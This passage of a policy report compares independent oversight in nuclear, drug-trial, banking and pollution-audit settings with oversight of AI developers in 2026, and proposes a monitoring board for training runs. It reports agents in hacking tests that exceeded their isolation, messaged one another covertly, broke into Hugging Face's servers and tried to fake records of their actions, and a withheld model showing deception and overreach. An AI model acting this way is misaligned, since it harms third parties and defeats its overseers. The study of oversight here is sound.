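PG&E must give the committee regular reports on matters such as emergency shutdowns and radiation exposure, and ensure that its staff cooperate during visits. *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP* (Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter, 2023) describes three days of meetings in March 2023. The committee's visitors met the vice-president in charge of the site and the senior NRC inspector stationed there, and discussed a recent emergency exercise.

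The committee also learns from the public. It usually holds three public meetings a year, and its lawyer told KCBX that many of its investigations began with people who attended them (*A public meeting in Avila Beach will focus on Diablo Canyon*, 2026). In June 2023 Bruce Severance, a local engineer, argued that radiation might have made the Unit 1 reactor vessel dangerously brittle. He complained that PG&E had set aside a 2003 test result in favour of a calculation. The committee's chair asked PG&E to respond, but its representative had no information to hand.

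The following February a consultant reported that the vessel should not be too brittle for a five-year extension (ExchangeMonitor's *Ex-NRC engineer tells Calif. State government Diablo Canyon Unit 1 is safe* (2024)). PG&E removed another test capsule from the reactor in 2025, and its *Testing Results Further Support Diablo Canyon Safety and Reliability* presents the results as further evidence that the plant can run safely until 2045. PG&E says it removed the capsule to support longer operation, so the committee may have had little influence on that decision. But the committee did give a detailed technical objection a public hearing.

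The committee has no authority over the plant or its staff. Under the charter, it sends its annual report to PG&E, which has 45 days to reply in writing, and then sends the report and reply to state officials. A 2022 law added the legislature and the NRC to the recipients. PG&E's early access to the report matters less than the operator's did at Davis-Besse, because the committee adopts its report at a public meeting. If PG&E rejects a recommendation, the state officials can ask the NRC to impose it, and PG&E can oppose the request. A trial monitoring board has no such route, but the committee's route works only if a politician chooses to use it.

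### The decision to keep the plant open

PG&E had planned to close the two reactors when their licences ran out in 2024 and 2025. The state then decided to consider keeping them open longer, and the utilities commission had to judge whether the cost would be "too high to justify". The cost depended partly on earthquake upgrades and on maintenance that PG&E had put off while it expected to close the plant.

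In December 2023 the commission had no recommendations from the safety committee on either subject. Noozhawk quotes the commission as saying it could not assess the costs without those recommendations and conditions from the NRC. It still conditionally approved the extension, until October 2029 for one reactor and October 2030 for the other, according to the American Public Power Association.

The commission treated the committee's advice as necessary and then acted without it. The commission had reasons to hurry, since the first licence had less than a year left and the NRC had only just accepted PG&E's application to renew it (Santa Barbara Independent's *NRC Accepts PG&E's Application for Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2023)). But an adviser who can't delay a decision may have no influence on it if the decision is made before the advice arrives. The state could have given the committee a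 deadline and barred a final decision before then.

*Local, state officials urge CA lawmakers to extend Diablo Canyon operations* (Santibañez-Molina, 2026) reports that the NRC has approved operation until 2045, but that the plant needs state approval to run past 2030. The safety committee was still reviewing data on embrittlement in October, according to KCBX's *Safety committee reviews embrittlement data from Diablo Canyon* (2026).

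### The arrangements compared

| Overseer | Appointed by | Paid by | Can see | Can do | Reports to | If the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite committee (Davis-Besse, 1987) | Company's nuclear chief | Company | Plant records and audits | Advise | Nuclear chief | No consequence in the licence |
| INPO review team | Industry's own safety body | Utilities | The plant at work | Advise | Utility's management | Pressure from other utilities |
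| Millstone overseer | Company, with NRC approval | Company | Whole site and its staff | Investigate and advise | Company and NRC together | NRC can keep reactors shut |
| Davis-Besse assessors | Company, but NRC could object | Company | Staff, records and work on site | Advise | Company, then NRC | NRC inspection and enforcement |
| Trial monitoring board | Usually the sponsor | Usually the sponsor | Unblinded results | Advise | Sponsor | Nothing automatic |
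| GSK's outside reviewer | Company, but inspector general could object | Company | Policies and samples of records | Test and report | Company, then inspector general | Fines, or exclusion for serious breaches |
| Bank risk committee | Bank's board | Bank | Reports from managers and risk officer | Oversee risk for the board | Full board | Supervisors may act |
| Gujarat auditor, usual terms | Factory | Factory | Emissions, on arranged visits | Report | Factory and regulator | Little, as regulator distrusts the reports |
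| Gujarat auditor, new terms | Random assignment | Central pool | Emissions, on arranged visits | Report | Factory and regulator | Penalties, mainly for the worst polluters |
| Diablo Canyon committee | Three state officials | Electricity customers | Plant records, staff and site | Advise | PG&E, then state officials and NRC | State officials can petition NRC |

Independent appointment and a strong sanction rarely go together. State officials appoint Diablo Canyon's committee, but PG&E can reject its advice and keep running the plant. At Millstone, the company proposed and paid its own overseer, but had to take the criticism seriously because its reactors were shut. The Gujarat results help explain the difference, since they show that appointment and pay affect whether reports are true, but firms act on them mainly when the sanction is severe. The new terms made auditors more honest at clean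 and dirty factories alike, but mainly the factories that faced severe penalties cut their pollution.

Who can cut off an overseer's funding seems to matter more than who provides it. The company pays in most of these arrangements, but at Millstone only the NRC could end the work. Funding from customers or a central pool would protect an overseer much less if the company could still replace it every year.

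Hardly any of these overseers can order a company to do anything, so their influence depends largely on who else hears their advice. The offsite committee, the INPO team, the usual trial board and the bank risk committee all report to people inside the company. If managers or directors reject a warning, outsiders may never find out. The board that challenged AstraZeneca's vaccine figures was an exception, because it could also write to government officials.

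## Independent oversight at AI developers in 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a product, a power that almost none of the overseers in nuclear plants, drug trials and banks had. Anthropic has a trust that elects some of its directors, and Illinois has passed a law that will require outside audits. These arrangements are recent, so most of the evidence on how they work comes from 2026.

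### The powers of OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which still controls the company that builds and sells its models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an oversight body of the board in 2024. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members in 2024 were a technology executive, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer.

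In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
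- It can require safeguards, or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive about safety.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

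The power to halt a model that passes the thresholds is especially valuable because OpenAI writes the thresholds and measures its own models against them. The committee also has some outside support, since OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court settles disputes under the agreement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same terms.

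The committee is weaker on independence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers and campaigners who had criticised the restructuring, reports that in September every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, but had not yet done so. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

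The nonprofit also owns a stake worth nearly $200 billion in the company. A delay that cut the company's value by 1 per cent would cost the nonprofit about $2 billion that it could otherwise spend on charity. The committee's members will certainly know about that loss when they make a safety decision, though they may not weigh it.

### How the committee has used them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives the committee a smaller role than its powers suggest. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

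Kolter testified in May 2026, in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence than a charter because it shows that the company has waited when the committee asked. But it doesn't show what would happen if managers strongly objected, and the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or for how long.

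Oversight faced a more difficult test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Some of the models, working as agents that carried out long tasks on their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had received warnings as early as May, when staff noticed agents leaving each other messages. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

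Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. Its chair is entitled to the information the company's directors receive, but that helps little if managers don't tell the directors either. The committee's clearest power is over releases, and these models were still in testing. Its approval right may extend to tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines that right.

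Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee has any staff of its own. Its members are part-time directors, so they presumably depend on the company's employees to explain technical results. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, but his description leaves out the nonprofit committee's power to halt a release.

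### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors to the company's board but has no comparable power over individual models. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They also advise the board and management on reducing AI's risks.

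According to Anthropic, its trustees choose new trustees in consultation with the company and have no financial stake in it. In January 2026 they appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). These rules protect independence better than OpenAI's arrangement, in which most committee members are also directors of the company they oversee.

Electing directors is a slow way for Anthropic's trustees to influence safety decisions. If the board approved a dangerous release, the model would already be in use by the time the trustees could replace directors. The trust therefore depends on choosing directors who will ask the right questions without further instruction. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a failsafe that lets a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. This protects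 the company from trustees who behave badly, but it also lets investors weaken the trust that is supposed to balance their interests.

No dispute between the trust and Anthropic seems to have become public, so nobody outside can say how the trustees would behave in one.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The best-known arrangements at three other developers were less independent, at least in 2025. Google DeepMind's safety framework referred decisions about dangerous capabilities to internal councils. A separate trust funds Meta's Oversight Board, but the board reviews decisions about what people post on Facebook and Instagram. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned in its risk framework to make particular employees responsible for particular risks. The DeepMind councils and xAI employees belong to the management whose decisions need checking. Google has since signed the White House accord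 of September 2026, which calls for an independent committee of the board.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that both laws rely mainly on what companies report about themselves.

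Companies can face penalties under California's law for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the legal requirements, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally and provides for outside testing, whereas the new framework mostly covers released models and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI can reply that its stricter commitments still stand, though they are easier to abandon than the ones the state can enforce.

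Illinois adopted a third law, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028 these developers must publish a framework that covers internal use as well as releases. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so officials may learn of some dangers before a model reaches the public.

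The duty to report incidents is narrow. Most of the incidents on the Illinois list involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that. A company must also report a model that deceives it to escape the company's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents in July had tried to fake the records of their own actions during a test designed to provoke hacking. A lawyer could argue for or against a duty to report this, and the company decides first, as a drug trial's sponsor does when it considers whether to report a harm.

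### The Illinois auditor

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The main rules on independence and access are:

- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
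- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.
- The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- It must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer may make it read them on site and restrict note-taking.
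- Its report must describe its procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any conflicts among its staff.

The ban on tying an auditor's pay to the audit's results is sensible, but it doesn't remove the main incentive to be lenient, because the developer chooses its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and may replace it after a year. The state can't reject the developer's choice, whereas the inspector general could reject GlaxoSmithKline's. The audit provisions also set no waiting period before the auditor can take other work from the developer, and they don't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, though even Gujarat's old rules did.

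The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior safety staff have real authority. Checking their authority could be useful, since an auditor might notice that a safety chief's objections never change anything. But the audit mainly tests whether a company follows its own framework, as GlaxoSmithKline's reviewer tested whether sales staff followed company policy, so a developer with a lax framework could pass.

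The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit provisions also entitle state officials only to a redacted copy, so those enforcing the law may not see the full report. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

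### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, though no law required it to. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would score them.

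The team had good access to the agents' records. It read the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI provided only about 285 of the transcripts at first, but after the team reported gaps, it invited them back twice and supplied the rest. The auditors at Davis-Besse, by contrast, never saw the videotapes of the reactor's lid.

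But the agreed scope left out most of what an overseer would want to know about the company. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well the company investigated the attack or whether its planned fixes would work. The scope also excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. So although METR could explain in detail what the agents had done, it could not judge whether managers should have stopped the tests in June.

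The team also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. METR argues that a thorough investigation would need to run every such model and search the training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Its dependence on OpenAI for access was a larger problem. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR states that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its findings, and its candour makes them easier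 to believe. Still, it faced much the same pressure that Little Harbor's 12-month bar at Millstone was meant to remove, except that METR needs future invitations instead of future fees.

Three people could not read all the records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The model made errors that the team missed for some time, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. Overseers in older industries often depended on the people they were checking, but they did not have to rely on the technology under review to examine the evidence.

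### The four overseers compared

| Overseer | Chosen by | Financial terms | Can see | Can do | Reports to | If the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Nonprofit's board | Company must supply reasonable resources | What the company's directors see on safety | Halt releases | Nonprofit's board | Nonprofit can remove company directors; California can go to court |
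| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Trustees have no stake in the company | Notice of major corporate changes | Elect directors and advise | Advises board and management | It can elect different directors |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Developer | Developer pays, but not by result | Materials reasonably needed | Report on compliance | Developer, then state and public with redactions | Fines if the developer breaks the law |
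| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI, by invitation | No fee, but free computing credits | Agents' records and some staff | Publish, subject to redaction | OpenAI and the public | Nothing automatic |

### Who decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, tests had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

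Giving up a planned release is expensive, so this is good evidence that safety tests can change what OpenAI does. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because Jain works for management and the company's leaders would normally make such a decision under the Preparedness Framework. It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee had any part in it. OpenAI also had business reasons to hold the model back, since customers don't want software that deceives them, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

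In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. He has a point, since managers who choose to withhold one model can also choose to release the next. A real test of the committee would be a model that managers wanted to release but the committee refused to approve. One of the two delays Kolter described may have been such a case, but his testimony that nobody pushed back suggests otherwise.

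### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the details or link the firings to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

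The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and concern three separate matters. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that she had received the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. It also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

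Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right. An employer may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and a safety researcher can mishandle secrets. But according to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies on outside investigators while Korbak was dealing with METR. If that is right, he may have had no clear rule to follow. OpenAI could settle whether he did by publishing the rules that applied at the time.

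The firings could weaken oversight even if they were justified. METR relied on OpenAI staff to explain how the company had assembled the data, and employees who saw METR's main contact lose his job may now answer only the questions they are asked. The dismissed researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to limit auditors' access, although Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

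Korbak and his colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee could ask an outsider to examine the three cases, as Little Harbor examined disputed disciplinary actions at Millstone. It could then publish the conclusion without revealing the confidential material.

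## Which features would work at AI developers

Little Harbor's reports changed Millstone because the NRC read them and could keep the reactors shut. An AI developer could hire an equally good reviewer and get much weaker results, because nobody has comparable power over it. Several features of the older arrangements are worth borrowing, but each relied on conditions in its own industry, and AI developers need a substitute for any condition they don't meet.

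### Stopping rules written in advance

A clinical trial's stopping rule works because the sponsor and the monitoring board agree on it before anyone sees results, and because the board sees data that the sponsor does not. AI developers have at least written rules in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early policies scheduled tests during training, before release and afterwards, and set conditions for halting development.

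But a developer can rewrite its own rule. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy listed the safeguards that each level of capability would require and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced that policy in February (Anthropic, 2026). In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite acknowledges that Anthropic had given the impression it would pause unilaterally under some conditions, and welcomes the end of some old requirements that they thought were distorting the company's safety work.

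A good argument against pausing alone is that if one developer stops and its rivals carry on, one of those rivals will build the most capable model, and it may be less careful. Drug companies have rivals too, but the FDA holds them all to the same standard. An AI stopping rule therefore needs to bind every leading developer, which requires a law. Until there is one, a company could agree that an outside body must approve any loosening of its stopping rule, and that no change takes effect during a training run. The ban on changes during a run would prevent a developer from doing what Silicon Valley Bank's managers did when they changed an assumption while in breach of a limit.

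Some proposals put the burden of proof on the developer instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could require one before a large training run, as they do for nuclear plants, and might eventually refuse permission for runs they think too risky. Safety cases suit dangers for which nobody can name a threshold, because the developer must explain why it is safe to go ahead.

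A safety case covers only the use its writers had in mind. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an attempt to reuse a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims. Google DeepMind had claimed only that scheming could not cause severe harm in Google's internal use, so another company wanting to build on the model had to design and justify its own controls. A developer should therefore have to make a new case at each step from internal use to public release.

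### Reports to the company and the regulator at once

At Millstone, Little Harbor sent its reports to the company and the NRC at the same time, and the NRC had engineers who could judge them. For AI, the natural recipient of such reports is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests some models before release, but it has little power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The institute points out that the agency's staffing limits how strong such a rule can be.

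California made a similar mistake with Diablo Canyon when it acted before its safety committee had given its advice. A better default would be for a release to wait for the agency's evaluation. The agency would need a deadline, after which a court or a senior official would decide, because otherwise it could block a model by doing nothing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving full audit reports to a developer's board and executives, but to regulators only in some cases. This limit seems too cautious, since officials could read the most sensitive pages at the developer's office. The paper also recommends letting developers correct factual errors and keeping a record of their comments. If the regulator received the first draft on the same day as the developer, it could see which criticisms were later removed.

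Developers can do this without a law by putting it in the auditor's contract. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They have set no date for the auditors to finish, so the contracts should include one.

### A bar on future work

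Little Harbor accepted a 12-month bar on further work for Northeast Utilities, but it could seek clients among the many other companies that ran reactors. An AI auditor has far fewer choices because there are only roughly five frontier labs, by the Institute for Security and Technology's count. An auditor that earned equal fees from all five would get 20 per cent of its income from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that rules in other fields often treat 10 or 15 per cent as the point at which one client threatens an auditor's independence. If auditors were also barred from working for a developer for a year after each audit, developers could soon run out of auditors.

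A single fixed term of perhaps four years would work better. If the company could neither renew the contract nor end it early, the auditor would have little to gain by pleasing its client. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool, as in Gujarat, would also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes strict independence rules for its two most demanding levels of audit, and at the lower of the two, someone other than the developer must pay.

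The paper also recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. But many of the experts hold shares in a developer or have recently worked for one. It proposes letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no direct stake in the company. This is a sensible compromise, since former employees know where to look.

None of this would have helped METR at OpenAI, because METR took no fee and worried about not being invited back. An overseer in that position needs a right of access, set by law or a multi-year contract, that the company can't withdraw after a critical report.

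### A chief risk officer who reports to the board

A bank's chief risk officer is most useful when directors control the officer's pay and dismissal, hear about disagreements with the chief executive, and are willing to act. Schuett found no sign that frontier developers had such an officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function, though he had only public information and some developers have changed since. The six accord companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, and a risk officer could report to it.

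It is less clear that directors could act on a warning. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). At Anthropic, which became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, the trust can appoint a majority of directors, but the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Directors may avoid a confrontation they expect to lose. A developer's risk officer should therefore also have a duty to report serious breaches of the company's limits to a regulator, as the OCC's standards expect of banks.

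Pay matters too. Many AI experts own shares in developers, so a developer should pay its risk officer mostly in cash.

Schuett would add an internal auditor. He applied the three lines model to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), and his later article concentrates on the third line, internal audit. He argues that a risk officer tells directors how large a risk is, while the chief auditor tells them how far to trust that estimate. The auditor might ask why the company skipped a test, or whether laboratory results apply to ordinary use.

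Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, see advantages in a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists. They find that audits of a model cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance, which cover matters such as who may approve a release or override a safety rule, are cheaper and stay valid for longer. A developer could sensibly start with governance, but it would still need people to examine the model, to avoid repeating the mistake made at Davis-Besse, where auditors checked a written report and never looked at the reactor's lid.

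### A confidential route for staff concerns

Workers at the Millstone nuclear plant took more concerns to the company once it handled them faster and an outsider investigated suspected reprisals. They could also go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff understood technical complaints.

Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. He imagines an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. The auditor could take the matter to the board without letting dangerous information out of the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that an ethics board could do the same, but only if employees trust it.

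Whether staff trust a promise of protection depends on what happened to the last person who spoke up. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in disputed circumstances, so its staff may doubt any promise that comes from the company alone. They need an outside body that can lawfully hear company secrets. A panel independent of management could also review disciplinary action against safety staff before it takes effect, a job that Millstone gave to a board of managers.

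A complaints route will still miss problems that nobody thinks worth reporting. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the auditor August (2026) describes a university chatbot that opened students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault but made no official record, because no rule required one. She finds that most organisations she audits keep no records of such near misses. AI developers have an advantage over nuclear plants because software can log every action an AI agent takes. They could record near misses automatically and let outsiders sample the logs, so that finding problems would not depend on someone being brave enough to report them.

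### A sanction outside the company's control

At Millstone and Wells Fargo, regulators imposed limits without needing the company's consent, and those limits cost the company more with every week of delay. US regulators have no comparable power over AI developers, and a $1 million state fine is trivial for a large developer.

A contract can give an external board some power over a developer. Schuett and colleagues point out that a developer can agree to be bound by such a board, but that the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. The agreed payment for a breach therefore has to be large. For example, a developer could promise to pay 5 per cent of a model's first-year revenue if it released the model against the board's decision. If the model earned $10 billion that year, the developer would owe $500 million.

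Resignation is a weaker threat. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. The resignations embarrassed Axon but left the board unable to oversee anything.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to refuse new training runs. It also proposes letting technical staff, as well as leaders, trigger an emergency pause. Both proposals are for a centralised project, but Congress could give a regulator similar authority over private developers.

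The Wells Fargo order suggests a milder sanction than shutting a company down. A regulator could bar a developer from starting a training run larger than its last one until an outside reviewer confirmed that it had fixed a problem. Officials would be more willing to impose this limit because hospitals and businesses could keep using the existing models.

### A monitoring board for one training run

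A monitoring board could combine these features. Suppose a developer plans to train a model for 100 days and then release it in stages, first to its own staff, then to a small share of customers and finally to everyone.

The developer and the board sign a charter before training begins and send a copy to the regulator. The charter sets out what the board will see, which results should lead to a pause and what happens if the two sides disagree. Nobody may loosen it during training.

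The board has five members: two specialists in testing AI models, a security expert, a statistician, and a chair who has overseen clinical trials or nuclear plants. An outside body appoints them and pays them from a pool that all developers pay into. Members may not hold shares in the developer, and they may not work for it for a year after leaving the board. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. According to the company, its trust has been able since April 2026 to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

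Most of the ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues examined had 10 to 20 members, but a smaller board can meet at a day's notice. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum can bias a board towards inaction. In this example, three members make a quorum, and any member can call an emergency session. The developer can't remove members for making decisions it dislikes.

Before training starts, the board gets the kind of information listed in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025): the expected dates, the computing power, a description of the training data and a forecast of what the model will be able to do. During training, it also gets test results, full records of the model's behavior in the tests, and reports of security breaches and near misses. If the developer changes a test, it must report results from both the old and new versions. A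 team that doesn't train the model prepares this information for the board, and board members can question staff without managers present.

| When the board meets | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Before training | Are the forecast, tests and safeguards good enough to start? |
| Days 25, 50, 75 and 100 | Should training continue? |
| Before each stage of release | Does the safety case cover the wider use? |
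| Two weeks into the limited release | Is the new model causing more harm than the old one? |
| Within 24 hours of a serious incident | Should the developer pause at once? |

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that regulators approve large training runs and that a board be able to pause a run if the model's progress is far ahead of its developer's projections. The thresholds combine these projections with a fixed limit. In this example, one test consists of 200 hacking tasks. The developer expects the model to complete 20 per cent of them on day 50 and 40 per cent by the end of the run. Everyone agrees that the developer's security is adequate for a model that completes up to 50 per cent.

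On day 50 the model completes 34 per cent. With 200 tasks, chance typically moves a score by about three points, so luck is a very unlikely explanation for a gap of 14. The developer's new forecast for the end of the run is 60 per cent. The model is still below the limit, but the board recommends a pause because it expects the model to pass the limit before the developer has better security. These steps follow:

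1. The chair tells the chief executive, the directors and the regulator at the same time.
2. Within 24 hours the developer saves a copy of the model, stops training it and stops using it for other work.
3. Within seven days the developer sends the board and the regulator a plan to strengthen its security.
4. The board checks the work, then either recommends resuming or explains what is missing.
5. If the developer disagrees, an independent panel decides within ten days. Training stays paused in the meantime, and resuming early triggers the penalty in the contract.

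If idle chips cost $2 million a day, a ten-day pause costs $20 million, but the developer can resume training from a saved copy of the model. A clinical trial that stops can rarely resume where it left off, because its patients may have changed treatment. A board overseeing a training run can therefore act on weaker evidence than a trial board could, at least before the model is released.

### Where the comparison with clinical trials fails

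A training run produces only one model, so it has no control group. The forecast is a poor substitute because the developer writes it and can avoid a pause by forecasting a high score. This is why the example also has a fixed limit.

The limited release makes a control group possible. The developer could choose 2 per cent of its customers at random, give half of them the new model and keep the others on the old one. If the new model is involved in 90 serious incidents and the old one in 60, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which could justify a pause. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for formal statistical tests of medical AI after release. It cites a review that found that only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had plans for such monitoring. The paper proposes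 separate tests for changes in the incoming data and for worse performance. An AI board should run both tests too, because customers may start using a model for riskier work.

Even a good comparison can miss a rare harm. If a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 tests, its true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If customers gave it 10 million similar tasks a day, it could behave dangerously in 30,000 of them. Drug trials also miss rare side effects, but a single AI failure could harm thousands of people rather than one patient.

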